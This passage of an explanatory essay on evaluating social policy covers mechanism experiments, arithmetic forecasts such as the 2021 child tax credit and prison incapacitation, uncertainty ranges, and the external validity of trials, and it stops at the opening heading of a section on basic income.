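When only one step is in doubt, researchers can test that step instead of the whole programme. Jens Ludwig, Jeffrey Kling and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed such "mechanism experiments" in 2011. Congdon, Kling and colleagues (2016), in *Social Policy*, develop the idea with the example of "broken windows" policing. Its supporters believe that visible disorder, such as graffiti and vandalism, encourages serious crime, and that the police should therefore pay more attention to minor offences.

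The obvious trial of broken windows policing would assign it to some cities and not others, which would be expensive. A cheaper way to test the theory behind it would be to buy some used cars, break the windows of half of them, park them in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and see whether serious crime rises. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo did something similar in the 1960s. In a 2008 study, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg created disorder, including graffiti, and found that littering and theft increased.

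If the broken windows made no difference to crime, and the policing could work only by reducing disorder, the government would not need the expensive trial. If crime rose sharply, the government might still need a full trial to learn how much disorder the police can prevent. The car experiment may also measure the effect of disorder on crime more precisely than a trial across cities, because the trial's results would also vary with how well each police force carried out the policy.

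A disappointing result rules out the policy only if it couldn't work in another way. For instance, officers who stop people for minor offences might find illegal weapons and prevent shootings, even if broken windows had no effect on crime. Breaking windows may also have a different effect from repairing them. Congdon and colleagues suggest that researchers could also clean up randomly chosen neighbourhoods, which would be closer to what the policy is meant to achieve.

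A similar test might have saved money on job training. The American government randomly assigned 21,000 people in a trial of services under the Job Training Partnership Act. The trial found no benefit for young people and modest gains for adults. Congdon and colleagues suggest that researchers could first have sent employers CVs with and without the qualifications the training provided. If employers had shown no more interest in the CVs with the qualifications, the full trial might have been unnecessary. The labour minister could do the same with CVs written before and after coaching, although this would not detect any benefit from greater confidence or better interview technique.

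The same approach could help with the minimum wage. If a restaurant chain randomly varied pay across its branches, economists could measure how much higher pay increased job applications and reduced departures. That would show how much power the chain had over wages, but not what would happen if all its competitors had to raise pay as well.

Mechanism experiments are less useful when a policy may work in many ways at once, especially if some of them interact or pull in opposite directions. In such cases, Congdon and colleagues recommend going straight to a trial of the whole policy, even if it does not reveal why the policy worked.

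## When can simple arithmetic predict what a policy will do?

Some policies work mainly by paying people an amount fixed by law. Arithmetic can predict the accounting effects of a policy well, because they follow from the programme's rules and the circumstances of the people it covers. Nobody needs an experiment to know that a $3,000 tax credit adds $3,000 to the income of a family that receives it, and the gross cost of a basic income can also be calculated. Behavioural effects depend on how people respond, for example by working less or by failing to fill in a form. Arithmetic can predict these effects only if someone supplies a figure for the response.

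### The 2021 child tax credit

Until 2021 the US child tax credit was worth up to $2,000 a child, but parents with no earnings got nothing and low earners got only part of it. In March 2021 Congress raised it for one year to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child, and let families with little or no income claim the full amount.

A couple with children aged four and eight might earn $20,000 and have $22,000 to live on before any child credit. The old rules gave such a family $2,625, which is 15 cents for each dollar earned above $2,500. The new rules gave it $6,600, which raised its resources from $24,625 to $28,600. The poverty line for a family of four averaged $27,740, so the new rules put the family above the line, but by only $860. If one parent had responded by earning $1,000 less, the family would have been poor again, though still almost $3,000 better off than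 under the old rules.

In *The Potential Poverty Reduction Effect of the American Rescue Plan*, Parolin, Collyer and colleagues (2021) made this kind of calculation for the whole country on the day the president signed the law. They used the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts tax credits and benefits such as food aid, and subtracts taxes and necessary expenses. They assumed unemployment would average 6 per cent, then worked out what families would get from the larger credit and other parts of the relief package, such as $1,400 payments and extended unemployment benefits. They predicted that the package would cut child poverty in 2021 from 13.5 to 5.9 per cent.

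The published child poverty rate for 2021 was 5.2 per cent, down from 9.7 per cent in 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). The official poverty measure, which leaves out tax credits, fell by only 0.7 points. Scripps News' *Could new poverty data renew push for expanding the child tax credit?* reports that child poverty rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022, after the larger credit and other relief expired. *The Potential Poverty Reduction Effect of the American Families Plan*, from Columbia University's Center on Poverty and Social Policy, had predicted that poverty would return to at least its pre-pandemic level. The government later found errors in its poverty lines for these years, but *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) puts the effect on the overall poverty rate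 for 2021 at no more than 0.3 points.

The forecast did well, but the test was easier than it looks. The Census Bureau calculates families' tax credits from the tax rules, as the forecasters did, rather than observing what families receive. The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) adds that most such models assume every eligible family files a tax return and gets its money. Comparing the forecast with the published rate therefore tested whether the forecasters were right about jobs, incomes and other benefits, but could not show how many families missed out on the credit.

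Much else changed between 2020 and 2021, so the fall from 9.7 to 5.2 per cent does not measure the effect of the larger credit either. To isolate that effect, *The Impact of the 2021 Expanded Child Tax Credit on Child Poverty* (Burns and Fox, 2022) recalculated every family's 2021 income under the old credit rules. The National Academies did the same with a model that corrects for benefits people forget or decline to report in surveys.

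| Estimate | Child poverty under the old credit | Under the larger credit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and Fox | 8.1% | 5.2% | 2.9 points (36%) |
| National Academies | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.7 points (38%) |

The two estimates disagree about how many children were poor but agree closely on the proportion the larger credit helped. Burns and Fox estimate that it lifted 2.1 million children out of poverty. The Center for American Progress' *Expanded Child Tax Credit* (2021) reports an advance forecast, for the credit alone, of nearly 5 million children, or a 45 per cent cut. Even an accounting effect depends on what other aid is in place, and part of the gap probably arose because other pandemic aid had already lifted many of the same children above the poverty line. The National Academies estimate that the child credit and a second credit for low earners together took about 2 million children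 out of poverty in 2021, but would have taken out 7 million without the other aid.

Families received half of the larger credit in 2022, when they filed their tax returns, but the published figures count all of it as 2021 income. If the money is counted when it arrived, the two credits cut child poverty in 2021 by 2.1 points instead of 2.9, and some of the benefit moves to 2022.

### How many parents would stop working?

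In 2021 Congress was also considering whether to extend the larger credit. Supporters mostly relied on estimates that ignored changes in behaviour. In *The Anti-Poverty, Targeting, and Labor Supply Effects*, Corinth, Meyer and colleagues (2021) objected that the new credit would remove a reward for work, because parents had needed earnings to get the old one. They calculated that the change would cut child poverty by 34 per cent if nobody changed their behaviour. But they predicted that 1.46 million parents would stop working, so child poverty would fall by at most 22 per cent and deep poverty (an income below half the poverty line) would not fall.

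A 2019 National Academies report had put the job losses from a similar policy at only 150,000. Corinth and colleagues found that it had counted just one of two effects. Parents with more money may feel less need to work, and both teams thought this effect was small. The 2019 report left out the lost reward for working, which accounted for 1.32 million of the 1.46 million. Once Corinth and colleagues had pointed out the omission, the dispute was mostly about one number. Unrath, Tollett and colleagues (2026), in *How Do State Child Tax Credits Affect Employment and Poverty?*, set out the formula:

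parents who stop working = working parents affected × percentage fall in the return to work × elasticity

The return to work is how much better off someone is with a job than without one. The elasticity is the percentage change in employment for each 1 per cent change in that return. Suppose the larger credit reduces the return to work by 10 per cent for a million working mothers. Here is what the formula gives with three elasticities that researchers have used or estimated:

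| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Mothers who stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Corinth and colleagues, for single mothers | 75,000 |
| 0.4 | Bastian | 40,000 |
| 0.048 | Recent state child credits | 4,800 |

The first two figures rest largely on studies of the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages. Bastian (2024), in *How Would a Permanent 2021 Child Tax Credit Expansion Affect Poverty*, predicts that 367,000 parents would stop working under a permanent version of the larger credit, and that child poverty would still fall by 28 per cent. The National Academies found that elasticities for unmarried mothers in the earned income tax credit studies run from 0.42 to 2.05. They also point out that these studies measured what happened when work began to pay more, and that nobody has tested whether parents respond equally strongly when it pays less.

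Parents did not leave work in large numbers in 2021. The National Academies judge the effects "very small, although not zero". Diane Schanzenbach and Michael Strain found no fall in employment across broad groups, but they did find one among mothers with little education, the group whose incentives changed most. Kevin Corinth complained in Senate testimony that people were misusing the 2021 studies to predict the effects of a permanent credit. His objection has merit, because few parents would give up a job for a payment that was due to end within months, and the pandemic was also disrupting work.

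State credits provide better evidence. California had a credit of about $1,000 for parents of children under six, and from 2022 it no longer required them to work. Children had to be under six at the end of the year, so *Work Requirements and Child Tax Benefits* (Goldin, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) compared mothers whose child turned six just before New Year with mothers whose child turned six just after. The two groups should be alike except that only the second could claim the credit. Removing the work requirement had no detectable effect on mothers' employment, and the study could rule out a fall of more than 0.28 percentage points.

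The federal change was bigger, reducing the reward for working by at least $2,000 a child for most parents, or $4,000 for a family with two children. If the response grows in proportion to the money, California's upper limit becomes about 1.1 percentage points, well below the 2.6 per cent of working parents that Corinth and colleagues predicted would leave work. However, the two groups of mothers differed only in whether they could claim the credit for one more year, and people may respond less to that than to a lasting change. They may also notice a state credit less than a federal one.

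The forecast of 1.46 million now looks too high, though nobody has observed a permanent credit of this size. Child poverty still falls under this forecast, which is the most pessimistic one. The choice of elasticity matters most to people who care mainly about deep poverty or about employment for its own sake.

### Counting the crimes that prison prevents

Arithmetic can produce much larger errors when its main input is how people behave. A person in prison cannot burgle houses, so a simple way to estimate how much crime prison prevents is to ask prisoners how many crimes they committed in the year before they went in, and multiply the average by the number of prisoners.

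In 1987 Edwin Zedlewski, of the US National Institute of Justice, estimated that a year in prison cost $25,000 and saved society about $430,000. He multiplied an average of 187 crimes a year per prisoner, taken from a survey of prisoners, by a cost of $2,300 per crime. The criminologists Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins replied that if each extra prisoner prevented 187 crimes, the growth in American prisons over the previous decade would already have eliminated crime.

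The average misleads because a few people commit far more crimes than the rest. If nine prisoners in ten each committed 5 crimes a year and the tenth committed 155, the average would be 20. Courts are more likely to have locked up the most active offenders already, so a government that expands its prisons will mostly add people like the other nine. Suppose these extra prisoners would commit 8 crimes a year on average if free.

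Two more corrections are needed. People commit fewer crimes as they get older, so past offending overstates what a prisoner would have done during a long sentence. And other people may take the prisoner's place. If the police arrest a street dealer, the customers are still there, and someone else will probably sell to them. A burglar is less likely to be replaced. The full calculation is:

crimes prevented = extra prisoners × crimes a year each × (1 − decline with age) × (1 − share replaced)

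With a 25 per cent decline for age and a third of the crimes replaced, 10,000 extra prisoners prevent a fifth of the crimes that the simple sum predicts:

| Calculation | Crimes prevented per extra prisoner each year | Total for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prisoner's past offending | 20 | 200,000 |
| Corrected for less active extra prisoners | 8 | 80,000 |
| Also corrected for age | 6 | 60,000 |
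| Also corrected for replacement | 4 | 40,000 |

These inputs are invented, but two mass releases show how much the real answer varies. In August 2006 Italy freed about a third of its prisoners under a collective pardon. Paolo Buonanno and Steven Raphael, in *Incarceration and Incapacitation* (2013), found that crime jumped, especially theft. The increase per released prisoner was smaller in provinces that had imprisoned more of their people, as one would expect if each extra prisoner would commit less crime than the last. An ordinary release might raise crime more, because pardoned prisoners who reoffended within five years had to serve the rest of their old sentence as well as the new one.

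California began sending fewer people to state prison in 2011, after the US Supreme Court ordered it to reduce overcrowding. Magnus Lofstrom and Raphael found no clear effect on violent crime. Property crime rose modestly, by roughly one extra car theft a year for each person no longer locked up. California's imprisonment rate had been several times Italy's, so the people it stopped locking up were probably much less dangerous than those released in Italy.

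Neither release supports multiplying by the average or concluding that prison prevents no crime. A government considering longer sentences should look for a release in a place with a similar imprisonment rate. Even then, these studies cover only the first few years and provide little evidence on whether prison makes people more likely to offend later.

### Predicting choices before a policy exists

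Economists can sometimes estimate the response to a new policy from choices people already make. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden and colleagues studied how commuters around San Francisco weighed time against money when choosing between cars and buses. They used the results to predict what share of commuters would use BART, a rail system that had not yet opened. Their forecast was 6.3 per cent, the official forecast was 15 per cent, and the actual share was 6.2 per cent. McFadden later admitted that they had been lucky to get so close.

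Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tried the idea on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school. Mexico had introduced it in randomly chosen villages, so they could check their prediction against a trial result. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (2008), they predicted the effect using only families who had not been offered the money.

None of these families had ever faced a school payment, but they did face a similar choice, because a child who went to school gave up the chance to earn a wage. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos a month and its son could earn 500. A payment of 200 pesos for attending school changes its options to 1,200 pesos with the boy at school and 1,500 with him at work. A family without the programme has the same two options if its income is 1,200 pesos and its son could earn 300. In general, with income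 y, child's wage w and payment b:

a family with (y, w) and the payment faces the same choice as a family with (y + b, w − b) and no payment

Todd and Wolpin could therefore predict how the first family would behave by looking at families like the second. For girls aged 12 to 15, the predictions were fairly close to the trial's results, including the larger effects at older ages. For boys, the predictions overstated the effects.

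The method assumes that families with different incomes and child wages are otherwise alike. If wages for boys are low mainly in remote villages, and parents there value school differently, comparing villages will give the wrong answer. The method also assumes that people treat a peso from the government like a peso of wages. Comparing wages could not predict the effects of a programme that works by changing what parents think of school.

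In an earlier paper, Todd and Wolpin used a more detailed model to compare payment schedules that Mexico had not tried. Nearly all children already attended primary school, so paying for the early grades changed little. The model predicted that moving that money to the later grades would have increased schooling more, for about the same cost. The trial tested only one schedule, so it could not have shown this by itself, but its results gave a reason to trust the prediction.

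### Medicaid work requirements

An American law passed in 2025 will soon test another set of forecasts. It requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or that they qualify for an exemption. States generally have to begin by January 2027. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, predicted that the requirement would leave 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034. In 2023 it said that a similar proposal would have a negligible effect on employment.

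Calculating insurance losses from the rules of a work requirement misses people who satisfy the rules but do not report that they do. Arkansas introduced a requirement for Medicaid in June 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage before a judge stopped it the following March. In *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019), Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed people aged 30 to 49, the group affected. More than 95 per cent seemed to meet the requirement already or to qualify for an exemption, so the rules alone implied that fewer than 5 in every 100 would lose their insurance. But many had not heard of the requirement or did not know how to report their hours. The survey found no increase in employment.

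The calculation leaves out eligible people who fail to prove that they qualify. If 5,000 out of 100,000 people do not meet the rules, and 15 per cent of the other 95,000 fail to complete the paperwork, 19,250 people lose coverage. That is almost four times the 5,000 who do not meet the rules, and about three-quarters of those who lose coverage were entitled to keep it.

Georgia's experience is harder to interpret. In July 2023 the state opened Medicaid to more poor adults if they could document 80 hours of activity a month. It had expected tens of thousands to enroll, but only about 4,300 had joined after a year. Georgians had to apply from scratch, whereas people in Arkansas were already enrolled, so the low take-up reflects the ordinary difficulty of signing people up as well as the work rule.

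Arkansas's policy is closer to the new law but still an imperfect guide. The state initially made people report their hours online, and the policy lasted less than a year, which may have been too short for anyone to find a job because of it. The new law tells states to check existing records, such as payroll data, before asking people for documents. If that works well, fewer eligible people will lose coverage than in Arkansas. These checks will help least with people whose work leaves few records, such as casual labourers.

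### Ranges instead of single figures

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticises forecasts that give an exact answer but depend on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) 2010 estimate that President Obama's health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The estimate had to account for a complicated law and millions of people's reactions to it, but the CBO gave no range. Manski does not blame the CBO's staff, since Congress expects a single figure, but he thinks they should publish a lower and an upper estimate.

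He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two experts make exact but contradictory predictions because they start from different assumptions. The forecasts of 150,000 and 1.46 million parents leaving work are an example. A politician could quote either as the finding of respected economists. The table of elasticities is more informative than either forecast because it shows which assumption produces which result.

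Suppose that each extra prisoner would commit 5 to 12 crimes a year if free, that ageing would reduce this by 10 to 40 per cent, and that other people would commit 10 to 50 per cent of the remaining crimes instead. Then imprisoning 10,000 more people would prevent between 15,000 and about 97,000 crimes a year. This range is wide, but it excludes the simple estimate of 200,000. The two ends are less likely than the middle unless the errors in the inputs are correlated, because each end requires all three inputs to be extreme in ways that push the result in the same direction.

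The National Academies have moved towards this approach. Their 2019 report gave one figure for lost jobs, but the 2026 report uses low, medium and high employment responses. Under these responses, the two tax credits together cut child poverty in 2021 by between 3.1 and 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 if behaviour is ignored. Including behaviour raises the estimate because the credit for low earners draws more parents into work than the larger child credit discourages from working.

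A range can still be too narrow if all its inputs come from the same kind of study. The National Academies compared studies of unmarried mothers that found elasticities from 0.42 to 2.05. A range based only on those studies would have excluded the much lower estimate of 0.048 from state credits.

Ranges also show when uncertainty affects the decision. In the Medicaid example, if between 5 and 25 per cent of eligible people fail to complete the paperwork, between 9,750 and 28,750 people lose coverage. An official who would accept 30,000 losses can go ahead, and one who would accept only 5,000 should not. For an official whose limit is 15,000, the decision depends on how many people fail to complete the paperwork, so it would make sense to test the reporting system in a few counties before anyone's insurance depends on it.

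## Is a trial from elsewhere better than knowledge of the place at hand?

Most of the evidence that reaches a minister comes from somewhere else. The states that now have to introduce Medicaid work requirements, for example, have Arkansas's experience to go on. Suppose a good randomised trial in another country found that job coaching raised employment by 5 percentage points. At home, the labour minister has only a rough comparison of coached and uncoached people from a few job centres, and the opinions of the staff. Whether a result found in one place, time or group holds in another is called external validity. Researchers disagree about how often results do hold elsewhere, and about whether weak local evidence is a better guide than strong evidence from another place.

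### What a trial leaves open

A well-run trial estimates the average effect on the people who took part in it. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that this alone does not justify expecting the same average elsewhere. Participants are rarely a random sample even of the local population, because researchers usually recruit whoever is willing and easy to reach.

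Most causes also work only under certain conditions. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if the wiring is faulty and something nearby will catch fire. Deaton and Cartwright call such conditions "support factors", and a programme's average effect depends on what share of people have them. Suppose coaching raises the chance of finding work by 10 points for people who live near employers with vacancies and does nothing for anyone else. If half the participants in the foreign trial lived near such employers, the average gain was 5 points. If only a fifth of the minister's clients do, the average gain at home will be 2 points, even if the trial was flawless.

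In *Evidence*, a collection of papers, Cartwright gives two conditions for a programme to have an effect of the same size in a new place. The programme must play the same causal role there, and the support factors it needs must be equally common on average. If either condition fails, the results could still match, but only by luck.

When researchers have recorded the support factors, a minister can adjust for them. If a trial reported its results separately for people near vacancies and people far from them, anyone could work out the figure of 2 points. This works only if the recorded factors include all the ones that matter and the trial included people in the conditions the minister faces. If the trial took place during a boom, reweighting its results cannot show what coaching does in a recession.

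Repeated success does not guarantee that a policy will work in the next place either. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken who learns to expect food whenever the farmer appears, until on Christmas morning he wrings her neck. A randomised trial would have misled her too, because her mistake was failing to understand why farmers keep chickens.

### Nutrition in Bangladesh and class sizes in California

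Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie illustrate the two conditions with a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It gave extra food to underweight young children and taught mothers how to feed them better, and malnutrition fell. Bangladesh then introduced a similar programme in the 1990s, with disappointing results. Mothers in Tamil Nadu generally decided what their children ate, but in rural Bangladesh men often did the shopping and a mother-in-law often ran the kitchen, so teaching mothers changed less. Some families also seem to have shared the extra food with others or used it to replace a meal.

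A more general description of the programme, such as "teach whoever controls the child's food", might have held in both places. Planners who used it would have had to find out who that was in Bangladesh. But this explanation is less secure because people worked it out after the programme had disappointed. Tamil Nadu's programme was not a randomised trial either, so its success may have been smaller than it looked. Even a perfect trial there, though, would not have shown how Bangladeshi households fed their children.

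California's problem in cutting class sizes was scale. In Tennessee in the 1980s, researchers randomly assigned pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 or regular classes of 22 to 25. *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) describes a reanalysis which found that the small classes raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations in first grade and 0.19 in third grade. In 1996 California began paying schools to cut early-grade classes from about 30 pupils to 20. Evaluators found no clear evidence that the reform raised scores.

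Planners could have predicted part of the trouble with simple arithmetic. Sixty pupils fill two classes of 30 but three classes of 20, so schools suddenly needed 50% more teachers in those grades. Many of the new teachers had little experience or lacked full credentials, and some schools had to hold lessons in libraries and other rooms. Tennessee's trial was small enough for schools to find good teachers and space. These support factors ran short in California because it applied the policy everywhere.

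### How much results vary

These examples were selected, and someone could select others in which programmes worked well in new places. Vivalt (2020) examined the question more systematically in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme. According to *Generalisability*, an online guide to trial design, a prediction based on other studies of the same programme and outcome typically had the right sign only 61 per cent of the time, and its typical error was about two and a half times the average effect. If a type of programme raises school attendance by 2 points on average, a minister's prediction of 2 points could therefore easily be wrong by about 5 points.

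Random guessing would get the sign right half the time, so 61 per cent is a poor score. The mistakes may matter less than this figure suggests, since many programmes have effects close to zero, and getting the sign of a tiny effect wrong makes little difference. Vivalt also found that the results varied noticeably less after accounting for each study's characteristics.

Cash payments to parents who send their children to school are one of the more dependable programmes. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of their effect on attendance, all but four of them positive. The payments can work only where parents want money and do not object to schooling, a school is within reach, and an agency pays out. Those conditions exist in many countries, so it makes sense that the direction of the effect usually carries over, but its size does not, with estimates ranging from a fall of 8 percentage points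 to a rise of 38.

Some of this scatter is chance, because even small trials of an identical programme would give different results. The economist Rachael Meager combined seven trials of microcredit (small loans to poor people) using a model that separates real differences between places from sampling error. VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* reports that about 60 per cent of the apparent variation was sampling error. The remaining differences were moderate, so a new country could learn a good deal from the seven trials together. Three leading researchers had informally predicted from the separate results that pooling them would reveal significant gains in business size and profits, but Meager's analysis did not.

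### Good evidence from far away or weak evidence from home

Selection bias distorts a local observational study, while a distant trial may accurately measure an effect that differs from the local one. Pritchett and Sandefur propose comparing the sizes of these two errors. The table does this for three cases they describe, with effects in standard deviations.

| Question | Simple local comparison | Better local estimate | Estimate from elsewhere | Error of the simple comparison | Error of the borrowed estimate |
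|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more pupils in a class, India | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.27 (Tennessee) | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Private schooling, Kenya | 0.78 | 0.98 | −0.10 (Chile) | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| Private schooling, Tanzania | −0.14 | 0.75 | 0.42 (Colombia) | 0.89 | 0.33 |

In India and Kenya, the crude local comparison was much more accurate than the estimate from abroad, but this is not a general rule. In Tanzania, state secondary schools took the best students through competitive exams, so private schools looked worse than state schools until researchers adjusted for who attended them. The Colombian estimate would have been a better guide there than the crude local comparison.

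The evidence in the table is thin. Only the Indian and Tennessee estimates come from randomised trials, and the Indian one is indirect because a remedial teacher took the weakest 20 pupils out for half the day, which shrank the class for the others but also changed who was in it. The World Bank economist Berk Özler objects that Pritchett and Sandefur treat a cut from 60 pupils to 50 as equivalent to a cut from 40 to 30. He also objects that one of their other comparisons depends on a Bangladeshi study that absurdly implied ten more pupils in a class raised scores by 3.5 SD. The Indian comparison does not depend on that study. The objection about class size is fair, but it is also a good reason not to apply Tennessee's result to India.

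Pritchett and Sandefur also call it incoherent to assume that effects are constant across countries while selection biases vary widely. Suppose private pupils score 0.1 SD higher than state pupils in one country and 0.9 SD higher in another, and a trial in a third country finds an effect of 0.4 SD. Anyone who applies 0.4 SD everywhere has to believe that selection bias lowered the first gap by 0.3 SD and raised the second by 0.5 SD. Özler replies that biases can run in opposite directions, as they did in Tanzania and Colombia. The assumption is therefore possible, but anyone who relies on it still needs a reason to think that only the biases differ.

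Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, made a similar comparison for private schools in 32 countries. Relying on rigorous estimates from elsewhere produced errors about three times as large as using each country's own observational estimate. Pritchett did not know the true effects, so he assumed that each one either equalled a cautious lower estimate based on the same local data or lay halfway between that and the ordinary local estimate. This assumption limits how wrong the local estimates can be, so the ratio probably overstates their advantage.

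### When distance matters more than bias

A formula shows what the choice depends on. Let e be the standard error of each study, b the typical bias of a local observational study, and t the typical amount by which a programme's true effect in one place differs from its average across places. The expected squared errors are then:

local observational study: e² + b²

average of n trials elsewhere: t² + (t² + e²)/n

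The first t² allows for the possibility that the minister's country is unusual, and the second for the possibility that the countries with trials are. Suppose e is 2 percentage points and t is 4. An unadjusted comparison of volunteers with other unemployed people might be biased by 10 points, and adjusting for age, schooling and work history might reduce the bias to 5.

| Evidence on job coaching | Expected squared error | Typical error (points) |
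|---|---|---|
| Local comparison, unadjusted | 104 | 10.2 |
| Local comparison, adjusted | 29 | 5.4 |
| One trial elsewhere | 36 | 6.0 |
| Average of five trials elsewhere | 20 | 4.5 |
| Adjusted local comparison and five trials, combined | 12 | 3.4 |

The adjusted local comparison is more accurate than one distant trial but less accurate than five. *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) found the same pattern for microcredit, migration and education programmes. Local evidence did better than a trial from another setting, but its advantage shrank as the number of trials grew. In this example, more trials cannot reduce the typical error below 4 points, because they don't show how the minister's country differs from the rest.

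Using both kinds of evidence is better than choosing one. If the adjusted local comparison suggests a gain of 12 points and the five trials average 4, weighting each by one over its squared error gives a combined estimate of about 7 points. This assumes the minister has already corrected the 12 for volunteers' keenness.

The value of t depends on the programme and on how similar the places are. Between two countries with similar job centres and unemployment rates, t might be 2 points instead of 4, and a single trial would then have a typical error of 3.5 points. A governor who wants to copy Mississippi's reading reforms faces both problems, because the evidence is observational and comes from another state.

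### The same programme under new management

Who runs a programme can matter more than which country it runs in. An early trial in western Kenya found that children learned more from extra teachers on short contracts, and the government planned to hire such teachers across the country. Tessa Bold and colleagues then ran parallel trials that randomly assigned schools to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, through the government, or not at all. Test scores rose where the charity provided the teacher, in very different parts of Kenya, but not where the government did. Bold and colleagues attribute the difference to delivery problems and to political resistance as the scheme grew.

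A Kenyan minister who had seen the first trial's results might have thought external validity was not an issue, because the evidence came from Kenya. Vivalt found the same tendency across many programmes. Those run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for study size.

Expanding a programme can also turn a benefit into a loss. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of a way of using fertiliser that raises cocoa yields. Farmers in a small trial earn more because they sell more cocoa at the same price. If every cocoa farmer adopts the method, the price falls. If yields rose by 20 per cent and the price fell by 30 per cent, farmers' revenue would fall by 16 per cent. The trial would still have measured the effect on yields correctly, and an economist could use that figure in a model of the cocoa market.

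### The case for using distant trials

Few defenders of trials think a minister should adopt a policy because of a single study. Özler, who worked at the World Bank for over a decade, knew of nobody there who wanted smaller classes everywhere because of one finding. He also points out that observational studies share most of the faults that critics find in trials. Researchers also choose locations for these studies for convenience, journals neglect null results from them, and the government programmes being studied are often hard to describe.

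Repeating a trial in enough places also makes it possible to test whether its results hold elsewhere, according to IGC, a research centre that studies economic growth. Researchers can predict one site's result from the others and see how far off they are. But the sites need to be reasonably typical. Hunt Allcott studied 111 randomised trials of letters that compared American households' energy use with their neighbours', and found that predictions from the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings in the next 101. The utilities that volunteered early had customers who responded more.

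A programme that has succeeded in several trials can still fail in a new place, for reasons someone could have foreseen. Deaton and Cartwright describe trials in six countries of a package that gave very poor families livestock, training and other support. It had largely positive and lasting effects in every country except Honduras, where the chickens died. A separate trial in South India found no benefit, because the control group had access to much the same help. A minister there could have checked this in advance by asking what else the government was offering. Cowen and Cartwright also warn that a few disappointing trials may lead officials to reject a programme that would have worked somewhere it had not been tested.

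Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster have turned such checks into a procedure. They ask what chain of events made the programme work, whether the new place has the conditions for it, how strong the general evidence is that people respond as the theory predicts, and whether a local organisation could deliver the programme. Pritchett, in *We Knew Fire Was Hot*, accepts that extending results to new places requires a framework of this kind, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

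One of their examples is a Kenyan programme that told schoolgirls how much more common HIV was among older men, which led fewer girls to become pregnant by them. When Rwanda was considering a similar programme, a quick survey found that many girls there already greatly overestimated how common HIV was among men, so accurate figures could have made them less careful. Judging the idea for Rwanda required both the trial, which had shown that girls act on information about risk, and the survey, which showed that the same information might have the opposite effect there.

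Local knowledge is most useful when it consists of facts that someone can verify. A job adviser who says that the nearest town has no vacancies is reporting a missing support factor. Saying that coaching will raise employment by 8 points is a forecast, and people who know a programme well often forecast badly. Officials seldom write such forecasts down or check them later, whereas anyone can compare a prediction based on one trial with the result of the next. The ministry should therefore ask staff who say "that won't work here" which condition is missing. AI forecasts may also help estimate the size of the effect, since the best model in Vivalt's later tests did much better than the average of past results.

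Deaton and Cartwright make a good case for learning from a neighbour's experience, even without a control group. Suppose a classroom method succeeded on average in a trial, but St Joseph's, one of the schools that took part, considers the method a failure. Teachers at St Mary's, which has similar pupils, could visit and find out what went wrong, such as materials arriving late or lessons being too long for the timetable. They could learn this even if St Joseph's is mistaken about the overall effect.

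### Trials designed for scale

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing a programme in the form a government would really use. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, did this with the Illinois State Treasurer's Office. Several American states offer parents small payments to open a college savings account, but nobody had tested these payments rigorously. Briscese and List sent offers to some of 734,070 residents through the state's existing email system, and chose amounts that Illinois could afford if many people accepted. The payments did not increase participation, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a small effect. The result applies to a larger email campaign in Illinois, though it might not apply if staff talked to parents in person.

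List has also proposed adding a third group to ordinary trials, which he calls "Option C". One group gets the programme under good conditions, another gets nothing, and the third gets the programme under the constraints it would face at scale, such as less experienced staff. In a trial of job coaching, the ministry could hire advisers for the third group as it would for a national scheme, instead of picking its best ones. The difference between the two coached groups would show how much of the benefit depends on exceptional staff, which might have been useful to know before Chicago expanded its programme for teenagers.

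A different design can measure what happens to people outside the programme. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested job-search help for young, educated unemployed people in France. They randomly varied the share of jobseekers offered help in each area, from none to all, and then randomly chose who within each area received the offer. They could then compare people who got no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did. The programme's gains faded, and they came partly at the expense of jobseekers who had not received help, especially where jobs were scarce. An ordinary trial would have overstated the programme's benefit by comparing participants with a control group that the programme had made worse off.

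## How did predictions about basic income and guaranteed jobs turn out?

Nobody can randomly assign half a country to a permanent basic income, a regular payment that everyone receives whether or not they work, so people who argue about it have to rely mostly on theory, calculation, examples and introspection. A 2018 argument about basic income is a convenient test of these methods, because researchers have since run trials that bear on several of its claims.

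The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Basic Income, Not Basic Jobs* on the blog Slate Star Codex while several American senators were considering a job guarantee, under which the government offers a job to anyone who wants one. He opposed the idea and argued for a basic income instead. He was responding to the writer Simon Sarris, who thought that many unhappy people need purpose, routine and company more than money, and that a job can provide these. Readers left more than a thousand comments, and Alexander published a selection in *Highlights From The Comments On Basic Jobs*.

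### What each side relied on

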